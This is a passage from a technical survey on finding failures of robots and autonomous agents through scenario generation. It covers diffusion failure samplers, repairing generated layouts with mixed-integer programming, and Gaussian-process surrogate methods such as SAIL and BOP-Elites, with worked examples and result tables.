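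To check the results, Wang and colleagues also ran about 770 million ordinary random simulations over three weeks, which produced roughly 5,000 collisions. They compared the model with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a Gaussian distribution to the most dangerous runs. Density measures how closely generated failures cluster around the real ones, and can exceed 1. Coverage is the share of real failures that have a generated failure nearby, which is a different measure from archive coverage.

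| Direction | Method | Samples that collide | Density | Coverage of real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | Diffusion | 21.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| South | Cross-entropy | 0% | – | – |
| North | Diffusion | 0.48% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| North | Cross-entropy | 1.30% | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| West | Diffusion | 0.94% | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| West | Cross-entropy | 0.69% | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| East | Diffusion | 1.60% | 0.89 | 0.78 |
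| East | Cross-entropy | 1.38% | 0.64 | 0.38 |

The diffusion model matches the real failures better in every direction. It is most useful for vehicles coming from the south, where random simulation finds only about one collision in 700,000 runs. For the other three directions, more than 98% of its samples still don't cause a collision. Training took 16 to 90 hours per direction, compared with about 32 for the cross-entropy method.

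Delecki and colleagues found an even larger difference in coverage on a simulated lunar lander, with 100,000 simulations per method. Their diffusion model covered 88% of the real failures. A reinforcement-learning method that looks for the most likely failure covered only 3%, although 91% of its samples were failures.

These samples are only as realistic as the assumed noise. Wang and colleagues chose a noise level that would make collisions reasonably frequent, so their collision rates do not apply to real roads.

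Sampling failures by likelihood gives a very different collection from the one in an archive. If vehicles came equally often from each direction, then at the failure rates in the random simulations, 1,000 failures would include about 867 from the north, 106 from the east, 25 from the west and one or two from the south. An archive with one cell per direction would hold one failure from each. The proportional sample shows which failures to expect most often under the assumed noise. The archive shows the conditions under which the agent can fail, but not that the northern failure is about 500 times as common as the southern one.

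Common failures can also keep a model from learning rare ones. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) first tried a single model for all four directions. Failures from the north soon dominated its training data and it missed other kinds, so they trained four separate models. Compressing each model from 1,000 denoising steps to one cut the time for 1,000 samples from 25 seconds to 0.28, but the north model's coverage of real failures fell from 0.90 to 0.20.

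### Widening the range of scenarios

A tester can combine generated scenes with explicit parameters. In the kitchen, the generator could design the room while two numbers set the stove's distance and the amount of water. The search could then combine a full pot with a distant stove. Explicit parameters can also make a scene invalid, such as by placing the stove inside a wall, so the tester has to check or repair the result.

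Dynasto's results suggest that combining a trained adversary with evolutionary search can help find failures, although Dynasto does not use a generator trained on human-made examples. Humeniuk and colleagues first trained another car to provoke crashes, then replayed its successful manoeuvres while a genetic algorithm varied the starting positions, lanes and speeds. This found 60–70% more valid failures than the trained car alone under the same evaluation budget.

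Another option is to widen the training data. Hagg and colleagues retrained their VAE on the varied shapes the direct search found, and the gap in diversity narrowed but remained significant. In the kitchen, adding scenes with a distant stove and a full pot would probably make the accident reachable, but the tester would first have to know that this combination was missing.

Finally, the tester can measure a scenario's distance from the data instead of forbidding distant scenarios. A VAE usually reproduces unfamiliar inputs less accurately, so its reconstruction error can serve as a rough distance. One of the automated checks that Riccio and Tonella tested discards any input whose error exceeds a cutoff, which is set to reject a chosen share of the real examples, such as 1%. A quality-diversity search could instead use the error as a measure, so that its archive ranges from failures in familiar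 scenes to failures in unusual ones. Where the tester also has an assumed probability density, as with sensor noise, the search could use that as a measure too.

The distant scenarios are worth keeping because an unfamiliar scenario can still be valid. Riccio and Tonella found that the automated checks had trouble with simple images that people recognised but that differed from the training data. A fixed cutoff could discard such images, whereas an archive would keep them for a person to judge.

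## Repairing invalid scenarios with mixed-integer programming

A generated kitchen can look tidy and still be useless for a test. Nikolaidis's examples are a kitchen with no pot and one where something blocks the robot's path to the pot. One misplaced counter can divide the room while barely changing how it looks, so a generator that imitates the look of its training examples will often make such mistakes.

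In a failure search, these scenes get high scores and stay in the archive. If the tester made validity the objective instead, as in the Mario study, the search would no longer look for scenes in which the agent does badly, and it would still waste simulations on invalid scenes. In that study, 24% of the scenes that CMA-ME stored with the tile measures were unplayable. Nikolaidis therefore recommends letting the search generate scenes freely and correcting each one before simulating it.

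### Writing the repair as an optimisation problem

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and others may be fractions. In the linear kind, the objective is a weighted sum of the variables, and each constraint sets a limit on such a sum. A repair program is written so that its solution is the valid layout closest to the generated one.

For each tile v and each type of object o, the variable x(v, o) is 1 if the repaired layout has that object on that tile, and 0 otherwise. If g(v) is the object that the generator put on tile v, the simplest edit cost is the number of changed tiles, or Hamming distance:

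minimise Σ [1 − x(v, g(v))], summed over all tiles v.

The constraints define a valid layout:

- One object per tile. For every tile, the sum of x(v, o) over all objects is 1. Floor counts as an object.
- Object counts. For example, the sum of x(v, pot) over all tiles is 1, and so is the sum of x(v, robot).
- Reachability. The robot can get to the pot.

Reachability is the hardest of these to express as a sum. The usual method is to imagine water that flows out of the robot's tile. Let y(u, v) ≥ 0 be the amount that flows from tile u to a neighbouring tile v, and let s(v) ≥ 0 be the amount that tile v supplies. The pot absorbs one unit, and every other tile passes on whatever it receives or supplies:

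s(v) + Σ y(u, v) = x(v, pot) + Σ y(v, u), where both sums run over the neighbours u of v.

With N tiles in total, two more constraints complete the program:

s(v) ≤ N x(v, robot) and y(v, u) ≤ N [1 − x(v, counter) − x(v, pot)].

The left constraint allows only the robot's tile to supply water, and the right one stops water from leaving a counter or a pot. Water can still enter the pot's tile, so the robot can reach the pot but not walk through it. A layout satisfies all of these constraints only if there is an open path from the robot to the pot.

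A solver typically starts by allowing fractional values for every variable, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower limit on the objective value. It then picks a variable with a fractional value, tries 0 and 1 as separate cases, and drops any case that cannot beat the best valid layout found so far. When no cases are left, that layout must have the lowest possible objective value. The number of cases can grow very quickly, so repair time is hard to predict.

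### A 3 × 3 kitchen solved by hand

Suppose the generator produces this kitchen, and the robot can move up, down, left and right.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Robot | Floor | Counter |
| Middle | Floor | Counter | Floor |
| Bottom | Counter | Floor | Pot |

The counters form a diagonal wall. Flow from the robot can reach the two floor tiles beside it, but counters block every path beyond them. The pot cannot receive its one unit of flow, so the layout is invalid.

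At least one tile has to change, and turning any one of the three counters into floor opens a path. For example, if the counter in the middle of the room becomes floor, one unit of water can flow from the robot through the top centre, middle centre and middle right tiles to the pot. All three repairs have an objective value of 1, and the solver returns one of them arbitrarily.

*Video Game Level Repair via Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (Zhang, Fontaine et al., 2020) uses an edit cost of 1 for moving an object by one tile and 10 for deleting it. Turning a counter into floor now has an edit cost of 10, whereas swapping two neighbouring tiles has an edit cost of only 2, because two objects move by one tile each. Of the 12 possible swaps in the kitchen, the four that involve the middle counter open a path, and the other eight leave the robot cut off. The minimum edit cost is therefore 2,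 and the repair keeps all three counters.

### Repairing Zelda levels

Zhang and colleagues tested this method on a simplified version of the game The Legend of Zelda, in which the player must collect a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies. They trained a GAN on 50 human-made levels. The repair program required exactly one player, one key and one door, walls around the edge, and enemies on less than 60% of the available space. The player also had to be able to reach the key and the door. The table compares 1,000 levels from each method with the human-made ones.

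| Levels | Playable | Playable and unique | Average path from key to door |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 24.3% | 12.9% | not reported |
| GAN with repair | 100% | 85.1% | 8.6 tiles |
| Random tiles with repair | 100% | 100% | 7.8 tiles |
| Human-made | 100% | not reported | 12.5 tiles |

A repair took 0.13 seconds on average, so 10,000 repairs would take about 22 minutes. For Pac-Man levels, which are larger and must not have dead ends, the average was 3.22 seconds.

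Repair makes even random tiles playable, so the reason to use a GAN is to imitate the style of human-designed levels. The human designers tended to put the key far from the door, though no constraint requires it. The GAN preserved a little of this tendency, but its repaired levels were still much closer to the random ones than to the human ones.

### Kitchens for a robot and a person

Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, put repair inside a quality-diversity search. They used a version of the game Overcooked in which two cooks share a kitchen and must deliver two soups. CMA-ME proposed latent vectors, a GAN turned each one into a kitchen of 15 × 10 tiles, a solver repaired the kitchen, and a simulator ran the team in it. They trained the GAN on 77 kitchens based on the commercial games, plus their mirror images. Repaired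 kitchens had one or two each of pots, onion dispensers, dish dispensers and serving points. Each search tested 10,000 kitchens and took 12 to 18 hours on 120 processors. When outcomes were random, they used the median of 50 runs per kitchen.

One search looked for failures of a robot that had to infer a person's current task from their movements. The simulated person followed simple rules and ignored the robot. The objective was the gap in performance between this robot and one that always knew the person's task. A kitchen with widely spaced objects slows both robots and so gets a low score, which keeps the search focused on failures of inference.

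In one kitchen the search found, a flaw in the simulated person caused the failure. The person picked up an onion just as the robot filled the last pot, then stood waiting at the pot and blocked the robot. In another kitchen, the flaw was in the robot. When the two got stuck in a corridor, the simulator made them take random steps to free themselves. The robot mistook the person's step backwards for a trip to the onion dispenser and did not make way.

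Another search looked for kitchens where the team did well but with varying fluency. It measured fluency by the percentage of time that both cooks were active at once and the number of time steps they spent stuck. Kitchens with long corridors had low fluency, and those with two pots and two easily accessible onion dispensers had high fluency.

These measures depend on the simulated person, so Fontaine and colleagues tested whether they hold for real people. They chose 12 kitchens from their archives, three for each of four types: even workload, uneven workload, high fluency and low fluency. In an online study, 27 people played all 12 in random order with the same robot. The share of time with both cooks active was significantly higher in the high-fluency kitchens. In the uneven kitchens, the two cooks differed significantly more in the ingredients they handled and the orders they delivered,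 but not in the plates they handled.

Time spent stuck did not differ significantly, because people quickly gave way to the robot. A blockage found in a failure search may therefore occur only because the simulated person never steps aside. The study supports the contrast between extreme kitchens but did not test whether each kitchen was in the right cell.

### Warehouses and neural cellular automata

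Repair becomes slow when layouts are large. In *Multi-Robot Coordination and Layout Design for Automated Warehousing*, Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) searched for warehouse layouts in which robots complete as many deliveries as possible, rather than for failures. MAP-Elites changed the tiles directly, without a generator. The solver then connected all the open space, gave each shelf at least two access points and restored the required number of shelves. One repair took up to two minutes, and one evaluation took up to ten. In the largest warehouse, with 36 × 33 tiles, the best layouts kept 200 robots moving in every run, whereas the usual human design always became congested.

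On a grid of 101 × 102 tiles, a single repair could take eight hours, and 10,000 repairs would take about nine years. In *Arbitrarily Scalable Environment Generators via Neural Cellular Automata* (2023), Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues therefore searched for layout generators instead of individual layouts. A neural cellular automaton is a small network that repeatedly updates each tile based on the tiles around it, so a pattern spreads across the grid. The search adjusts the network's 1,500 to 3,000 weights, regardless of grid size. The researchers used CMA-MAE to find good weights on a 36 × 33 grid and repaired every layout there. The finished network then produced the large layout, which needed only one repair.

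The search objective also included the share of tiles that repair left unchanged, multiplied by a weight, to encourage generators that need little repair. The table shows the best generator for each weight on the large grid. In the uneven warehouse, robots used the workstations on one side five times as often as those on the other.

| Warehouse | Weight | Unchanged tiles | Repair time | Runs without congestion |
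|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 95% | 229 seconds | 0% |
| Even | 1 | 84% | 9,278 seconds | 0% |
| Even | 5 | 99% | 20 seconds | 90% |
| Uneven | 0 | 85% | 1,377 seconds | 62% |
| Uneven | 1 | 96% | 27 seconds | 8% |
| Uneven | 5 | 86% | 15,656 seconds | 84% |

Layouts that needed few changes were much faster to repair. A higher weight did not reliably produce such layouts, although the highest weight gave the least congestion in both warehouses. Each row covers only one generator, so these results are weak evidence for any particular weight.

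The automata also filled 33% of the archive in the even warehouse, while a direct search of the tiles that used a surrogate model filled 2%. Much of that gap arises because one measure was the regularity of the tile patterns, which direct search could hardly vary. On mazes, where the measures were the number of walls and the path length, the automata filled 54% and direct search filled 40%.

Regular patterns can make a test too easy. An agent trained in small mazes solved a large maze generated by an automaton in 93% of runs, but averaged 22% in other large mazes with the same number of walls and similar path lengths. A tester who generated environments only with automata could miss many failures. *QD-MAPPER* (2024) uses automata and repair to test path-finding algorithms, and keeps the number of obstacles within a set range.

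### How repair changes the search

The kitchen and warehouse searches compute the objective and the agent-based measures after repair, because the agent acts in the repaired layout. Measures computed before repair could put a scenario in the wrong archive cell.

Repair can make different proposals identical. Suppose the solver repairs the 3 × 3 kitchen by turning the bottom left counter into floor. If another latent vector produces the repaired kitchen directly, the search simulates the same layout twice. In the Zelda study, 14.9% of the repaired levels were duplicates, but 77% of these came directly from the GAN, so repair caused duplicates in only about 3% of levels. With a deterministic simulator, a tester could save time by reusing the results of layouts already simulated.

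Repair can also turn a small difference between scenarios into a larger one. A kitchen with floor in the top right corner differs from the original in one tile and needs no repair. After the solver repairs the original by opening its bottom left corner, the two kitchens differ in two tiles, and the robot walks around the room on opposite sides. Such jumps make it harder for CMA-ME to learn which direction to search in. They may be one reason CMA-ME beat random latent vectors by only 624 kitchens to 563 in a run of the Overcooked search. Its lead was much larger in the Mario study, but the generator and measures were also different.

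When several repairs tie, the solver's arbitrary choice among them can decide whether the agent fails. Zhang and colleagues found that some combinations of a generated warehouse and the solver's random seed led to congestion. They suggest repeating the repair with another seed. The Overcooked archive stores latent vectors, so reproducing a failure requires the same solver settings unless the repaired layout is stored too.

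*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* stores the repaired scene. Its scenes have continuous object positions, so the solver minimises the squared distance between the proposed and the repaired parameters. If the instruction is to pick up the bowl next to the plate, the solver moves the bowl and plate close together. The search subtracts the squared distance from the improvement it passes to CMA-ES. With a failure rate of 0.75, a threshold of 0.30 and an object moved by 0.3, the improvement passed is 0.75 − 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.36. The penalty steers later proposals towards scenes that need little repair, but it does not lower the failure rate recorded in the archive.

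### Constrained training, learned repair and rejection

Ordinary GAN training does not include the repair step, so the generator can produce outputs that differ slightly as numbers but become the same level after repair. *GenCO* (Ferber, Zharmagambetov et al., 2024) places the solver between the generator and the discriminator during training, so that the discriminator receives only valid levels and can penalise repeats. It uses approximate gradients to train the generator through the solver. With the same 50 Zelda levels, GenCO produced 995 unique levels out of 1,000, compared with 520 for repair after training. The advantage may be smaller than this suggests, because the original Zelda study, whose solver used a different edit cost, found 851 unique levels with repair after training.

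Training with a solver is slow. When Zhang and colleagues tried a similar approach in 2020, training took 55 hours even with only the constraints on object counts. Of the 1,000 levels the trained generator produced, 747 were unique and playable.

Other methods learn to repair from examples, which is useful when the rules are hard to write down. *A Novel CNet-assisted Evolutionary Level Repairer* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to recognise misplaced tiles in Mario levels from the tiles around them, and uses a genetic algorithm to choose replacements. After repair, deliberately damaged levels had on average 6.7% as many wrong tiles as before. *From Unstable to Playable* (2025) applies automatic repair to Angry Birds levels, whose structures must not collapse under their own weight. The repair stabilised only 17.8% of the unstable levels from one generator and 23.2% from another.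 Unlike an exact solver, these methods do not guarantee a valid result.

*Guided Game Level Repair via Explainable AI* (2024) uses a classifier's explanations to weight the edits. *Evolutionary Level Repair* (Bhaumik, Yannakakis and colleagues, 2025) uses evolutionary and quality-diversity algorithms to search for small changes that make a level work.

The simplest alternative is to check each scene and discard the invalid ones. Since 24.3% of the GAN's scenes were playable, a tester would need to generate about four for each playable one, which adds little time if generating and checking are much faster than simulating. But discarding scenes also narrows the range. The Zelda GAN's unrepaired playable levels were less varied than the repaired ones, and their tile patterns were less like those in the human levels. Rejection therefore works best when most scenes are already valid.

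### Solvable but implausible scenarios

A solver guarantees only the constraints that the tester writes down, so a repaired scene may not be typical or likely. When Fontaine and colleagues changed kitchen tiles at random and repaired the results, the kitchens were solvable but had empty rooms and lacked the partial symmetry of human designs. Repair can also introduce implausible features. In a factory version of the warehouse task, the best generators placed no workstations, and the solver added them wherever the constraints allowed.

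The Overcooked program's solvability constraint requires that the person can reach the robot and every important object. This normally means that the robot can reach those objects too, but in a kitchen that is one long corridor, the person could block the robot's way to the pot. Fontaine and colleagues found the constraint sufficient in practice for large kitchens.

Minimising the number of edits may also favour awkward scenes. When a room is split in two, the repair with the fewest edits is often a gap one tile wide, so repaired archives could contain more narrow passages than real kitchens do. A tester could require wider paths, or check how many failures happen at tiles the solver changed.

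Repair removes scenes in which the task is impossible. But people sometimes leave chairs in the way or put pots out of reach, and a robot should then stop safely. Testing whether it does requires a separate search without the reachability constraint, using an objective such as collisions or dropped objects instead of completion time.

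## Gaussian-process surrogates for very small simulation budgets

Even when repair keeps a search from simulating impossible scenes, MAP-Elites and its relatives still need many thousands of simulations. *CA-EC* (2026), a paper on optimisation in general, gives a practical limit of a few hundred to a few thousand evaluations when each takes minutes or hours. A tester with such a small simulation budget can train a surrogate model on the scenarios already simulated and use its predictions to choose the next ones. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which can learn from little data and gives an uncertainty estimate with each prediction.

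### Predicting a value and its uncertainty

A Gaussian process assumes that similar scenarios have similar outcomes. A function called the kernel turns the distance between two scenarios into a correlation, for example

k(θ, θ′) = exp(−‖θ − θ′‖² / 2ℓ²),

where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades. Let y be the list of objective values from the n scenarios simulated so far, K the n × n matrix of correlations between them, and k the list of their correlations with a new scenario θ. The model predicts a normal distribution for the new scenario's objective value, with mean and variance

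μ(θ) = m + kᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m) and σ²(θ) = s² (1 − kᵀ K⁻¹ k).

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation that the model assumes before it has any data.

In the kitchen test, take m = 0.50, s = 0.30 and ℓ = 0.20, and suppose the tester has simulated one scenario, with a stove distance of 0.50 and an objective value of 0.80. A scenario with a stove distance of 0.60 has a correlation of 0.88 with it, so the model predicts 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.14. At a distance of 0.90 the correlation is only 0.14, so the prediction falls back to 0.54 and the standard deviation is almost the full 0.30.

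Software usually sets the length scale to the value that makes the simulated results most probable. It can also fit a separate length scale for each parameter, so that parameters with little effect on the outcome add little to the distance.

Bayesian optimisation uses such a model to choose which scenario to simulate next. It fits the model, finds the scenario with the highest value of an acquisition function, simulates it, adds the result to the data and repeats. The acquisition function balances scenarios with high predictions against scenarios with uncertain ones. A simple example is the upper confidence bound, μ + κσ, where κ sets the weight of the uncertainty.

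### SAIL: one optimistic candidate per cell

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation looks for a single best solution. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret, 2017) extends it to a whole archive of solutions with an algorithm called SAIL (Surrogate-Assisted Illumination).

1. Initialise. Simulate a small set of scenarios spread evenly over the parameter space.
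2. Fit a Gaussian process to all the objective values so far.
3. Fill an acquisition map. Run MAP-Elites with μ + κσ as the objective, using only the model. Each cell ends up with its most promising candidate.
4. Simulate a sample. Pick cells spread evenly over the map, simulate their candidates and add the results to the data. Return to step 2 until the simulation budget runs out.
5. Produce a prediction map. Run MAP-Elites once more with μ alone as the objective, so that each cell holds the scenario with the highest predicted value.

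Suppose two scenarios fall in the same cell of the acquisition map and κ = 1. The first has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which gives 0.65. The second has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20, which gives 0.70. The map keeps the second scenario, and SAIL simulates it if step 4 picks that cell. With κ below about 0.67, the map would keep the first.

Many acquisition functions compare a candidate with the best result so far. Gaier and colleagues avoided these because comparison with a global best would give candidates in weaker cells very low scores, and many cells have no simulated scenario of their own to compare with.

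### Wings and bicycle shells

Gaier and colleagues tested SAIL on the cross-section of an aircraft wing, with ten parameters and low drag as the objective. The two measures, the height and position of the highest point, defined a grid of 625 cells, of which 577 could be filled. SAIL ran 1,000 simulations, starting with 50 and adding ten at a time. For comparison, CMA-ES searched each cell separately in 20 runs of 1,000 evaluations each, about 11.5 million evaluations in total.

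SAIL's designs came within 5% of the best known value in nearly half the cells. MAP-Elites did worse even with 100,000 evaluations. More than 90% of SAIL's drag predictions were within 5% of the simulated value, and the larger errors clustered where the simulator often failed to return a valid result. These percentages apply to the logarithm of the drag, so they understate the differences in drag itself. If the logarithm is natural, a 5% error in a log value of 5 changes the drag by about a quarter.

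On the best designs, a model trained on the designs SAIL chose to simulate had about a tenth of the squared error of a model trained on evenly spread designs. Choosing designs by the predicted mean alone or the uncertainty alone also reduced the error, but by less.

Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2018), in *Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination*, then designed shells for enclosed bicycles, with 16 parameters and a slower three-dimensional simulator. The 1,000 simulations took more than a day, while fitting the models and making predictions took less than 20 minutes. MAP-Elites with 100,000 evaluations would have taken over four months, so they compared two ways of describing the shells instead. For both, the model predicted the drag of most designs to within 5%.

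A prediction map can use a different grid from the search. Gaier and colleagues drew one with 250 × 250 cells from a model built on a 25 × 25 grid. A tester could likewise zoom in on a range of conditions, or replace one measure with another, without running more simulations.

### Measures that depend on the rollout

Step 3 sorts thousands of candidates into cells without simulating them, so SAIL needs measures that can be computed quickly from the scenario parameters. In the joystick task, the distance between the bottles would qualify. The user's apparent rationality depends on the run, as do many other measures in agent testing, including path length, time spent stuck and the number of near-collisions.

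Surrogate-assisted phenotypic niching (SPHEN) adds a separate Gaussian process for each measure but otherwise keeps SAIL's loop (Hagg, Wilde and colleagues, 2021, *Designing Air Flow with Surrogate-assisted Phenotypic Niching*). SPHEN puts each candidate in the cell given by its predicted means and ignores the uncertainty of those predictions. It trains the measure models on whatever simulations the search for high objective values produces, and chooses none specifically to improve them.

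In a test on polygons with 16 parameters, the objective was symmetry and the measures were area and circumference. SPHEN and SAIL filled about the same number of cells with 1,024 evaluations of the objective, but SAIL also had to compute the measures of about 2.1 million candidates. MAP-Elites found more symmetrical polygons than either, but it used 65,536 evaluations.

Hagg and colleagues then looked for building outlines that keep wind speeds low, with area and turbulence as the measures. Computing turbulence requires a ten-minute simulation. One SPHEN run took 23 hours and returned 494 shapes. They estimate that MAP-Elites would have needed two months and SAIL more than five years. The method is still used for such problems. *Full Domain Analysis in Fluid Dynamics* (2025) reports a search with 1,000 simulations and 2.25 million surrogate evaluations.

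Ignoring uncertainty in the predicted measures leaves holes in the map, because some scenarios turn out to belong in other cells. In the polygon test, typical errors were 0.012 and 0.016 on measures scaled from 0 to 1. If the errors are normally distributed and the polygons are equally likely to lie anywhere within their cells, about 59% would land in the wrong cell of a 32 × 32 grid, and 33% on a 16 × 16 grid. Hagg and colleagues filled most of the holes by searching on the finer grid and then merging its cells into the coarser one.

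### BOP-Elites: weighing gains by the chance of each cell

*BOP-Elites, a Bayesian Optimisation Approach to Quality Diversity Search* (Kent, Gaier and colleagues, 2023) also models the measures but accounts for uncertainty in the predicted measures. Its acquisition function estimates how much the archive's QD-score would rise if the tester simulated a given scenario θ.

Let eᵣ be the objective value of the elite in cell r, or 0 if the cell is empty. If θ lands in that cell, it adds f(θ) − eᵣ when this is positive and nothing otherwise. Since the model predicts a normal distribution for f(θ), the average gain has an exact formula, known as the expected improvement:

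EIᵣ(θ) = (μ − eᵣ) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − eᵣ)/σ,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density.

The scenario may not land in cell r, however. If the model predicts a measure with mean b and standard deviation s, the probability that it falls between the cell's lower limit L and upper limit U is

Φ((U − b)/s) − Φ((L − b)/s).

Multiplying these probabilities over all the measures gives Pᵣ(θ), the probability of landing in cell r. Because a scenario lands in only one cell, its expected contribution is the sum over all cells,

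EJIE(θ) = Σ Pᵣ(θ) EIᵣ(θ),

which Kent and colleagues call the expected joint improvement of elites.

This derivation treats the errors in the objective and the measures as independent. That may be a poor assumption in agent testing, where an early crash can both raise the objective and shorten the path.

For example, the model might predict that a scenario has an objective value of 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a measure of 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The predicted measure is close to the boundary between two cells at 0.50.

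| | Lower cell, 0.25 to 0.50 | Upper cell, 0.50 to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Current elite | 0.65 | empty |
| Probability of landing there | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Expected improvement | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Contribution to the sum | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The total is 0.22, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely cell. SPHEN would assign the scenario to the lower cell and compare it only with candidates there.

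In the same example, if no scenario can reach the upper cell, the model keeps predicting a gain that never occurs, and the search gets stuck at the boundary. BOP-Elites therefore ignores cells whose probability is below a cutoff and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1. The cutoff starts at one divided by the number of cells and rises towards one half as data accumulate. With a cutoff of 0.4, the scenario above would be worth only 0.02.

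Scenarios that the simulator rejects cause similar trouble, because they return no result to update the model, which then keeps selecting them. Kent and colleagues train a separate classifier to estimate the probability that a scenario is valid and multiply the acquisition function by that probability. On the wing problem, BOP-Elites proposed an average of 83 invalid designs per run, compared with 373 for SAIL.

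### Results against MAP-Elites

Kent and colleagues compared the algorithms on wing design and several synthetic functions, repeating each experiment 100 times. The table gives average QD-scores on a 25 × 25 grid, counting only simulated solutions. The surrogate column shows SAIL for the wing, where the measures take little compute, and SPHEN for the synthetic functions.

| Problem | Parameters | BOP-Elites, 1,250 evaluations | SAIL or SPHEN, 1,250 | MAP-Elites, 1,250 | MAP-Elites, 50,000 |
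|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra's Bird function | 2 | 79,973 | 68,587 | 25,474 | 79,034 |
| Planar arm | 4 | 500 | 464 | 140 | 493 |
| Rosenbrock function | 6 | 903,548 | 822,087 | 254,850 | 899,303 |
| Wing | 10 | 2,207 | 1,833 | 293 | 2,059 |

BOP-Elites beats MAP-Elites by only 0.5% to 7% when MAP-Elites has 40 times the budget, so its main advantage is that it needs fewer simulations. The table also understates the performance of SPHEN, which normally returns a prediction map. When Kent and colleagues evaluated the solutions in that map, SPHEN scored 79,553 on Mishra's Bird and 896,067 on the Rosenbrock function. On Mishra's Bird, 50,000 evenly spread samples scored 79,536, more than MAP-Elites, so that problem is a weak test of search algorithms.

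With 2,500 cells and the same 1,250 evaluations, BOP-Elites could not visit every cell. It scored 987 on the arm, while MAP-Elites scored 1,742 with 50,000 evaluations. Kent and colleagues got 1,765 by running BOP-Elites on the 25 × 25 grid and using its final models to predict an elite for each of the 2,500 cells.

The experiments suggest that two evaluations per cell are often enough. By that rule, a tester who can run 1,000 rollouts and needs ten to evaluate each scenario should use an archive of about 50 cells. The experiments assumed deterministic outcomes, but a tester can account for noise by adding its variance to the diagonal of the Gaussian process's covariance matrix.

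### Gaussian processes in searches for agent failures

No published study seems to have used SAIL, SPHEN or BOP-Elites to look for an agent's failures. Researchers have tested them mainly on aerodynamic design and synthetic functions. For instance, *Prototype Discovery using Quality-Diversity* (Hagg, Asteroth and Bäck, 2018) applied SAIL to a car's side mirror.

Gaussian processes are common in failure searches that don't keep an archive. *AutoODD* (2025) mentions one line of work that models how close a controller comes to breaking a formal rule and another that applies Bayesian optimisation to a traffic simulator controlled by text prompts.

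*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) tests a neural network that detects runways from an approaching aircraft. A scenario has only two parameters, the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway, and the only result is whether the network misses the runway. The method runs some simulations where the surrogate's predictions are uncertain, some near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and some inside predicted failure regions. It favours conditions likely to occur in operation, because the aim is to estimate the overall probability of failure.

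Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, compared their method with BAMS, which uses a Gaussian process. One comparison used a four-legged robot with three scenario parameters and a budget of 30 tests. About 50% of the scenarios BAMS chose were failures, compared with 60% for their method. About 20% of their method's scenarios were severe failures, while BAMS found none. These results are averages over only two runs.

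### Where the approach breaks down

Fitting a Gaussian process exactly requires inverting the matrix K, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of simulations, so ten times as many simulations take about a thousand times as long to fit. Gaier and colleagues consider exact fitting infeasible beyond a few thousand samples, and Kent and colleagues stopped at 1,250 because predictions had become slow. Approximations that summarise the data with fewer points can make larger numbers of simulations practical. With a fast simulator, though, running MAP-Elites or CMA-MAE directly is often simpler.

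Scenarios with many parameters are harder to model, because almost every new scenario is far from all the simulated ones. With parameters between 0 and 1 and a length scale of 0.5, two scenarios a typical distance apart have a correlation of 0.51 for two parameters, 0.05 for nine and 0.00002 for 32, the number of dimensions in the Mario latent space. When correlations are close to zero, the model predicts little more than the average. Using a separate length scale for each parameter helps if only a few parameters matter, which may be why SAIL worked with 16 parameters on the bicycle shells. Kent and colleagues give ten parameters as the usual limit.

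Parashar and colleagues found that BAMS deteriorated over a budget of 170 tests on driving scenes described by 384 numbers. They attribute this to the Gaussian process, but the methods they compared also choose scenarios differently, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Neural surrogates, such as the learned world model that *DreamTest* (2026) uses to test reinforcement-learning agents, can handle larger inputs but usually need more data.

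A Gaussian process assumes that similar scenarios have similar outcomes, which is false near an abrupt boundary between passing and failing. If the arm succeeds at a stove distance of 0.4 and drops the pot at 0.6, a model with a prior mean of 0.5 predicts a failure score of 0.5 halfway between, wherever the real boundary lies. The model's uncertainty, σ, doesn't reveal the boundary either. For fixed kernel settings, it depends on the positions of the simulated scenarios but not on their results, so σ would be just as large if the arm had succeeded at both distances.

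Moss and colleagues adapt the model by using a kernel that allows sharper changes between neighbours and by converting passes and failures to a scale on which the prediction always corresponds to a probability p between 0 and 1. They direct simulations to the predicted boundary using p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. A smoother objective would help here too, as it does for gradients.

The prediction map can contain scenarios that nobody has simulated. MAP-Elites picks the scenario with the highest prediction in each cell, which favours scenarios that the model overestimates. A predicted failure may therefore be harmless, and a cell with a low prediction may still contain a failure. BOP-Elites also returns an archive of simulated scenarios, which is safer to report.

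Simulating every elite in a 25 × 25 prediction map would take up to 625 more runs. *SimFusion* (2026), which tests automated driving, describes a rule that needs fewer runs because it accepts a prediction if the error interval lies entirely on the passing or the failing side, and simulates the scenario only if it doesn't. If scores above 0.5 count as failures and the typical error is 0.1, the rule accepts a prediction of 0.75 but simulates a scenario predicted to score 0.55. The typical error comes from separate validation scenarios, so it probably understates the error for elites chosen for their high predictions. A tester should therefore simulate any failure before reporting it, even if the rule accepts the prediction.

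## Neural networks that predict how the agent will behave

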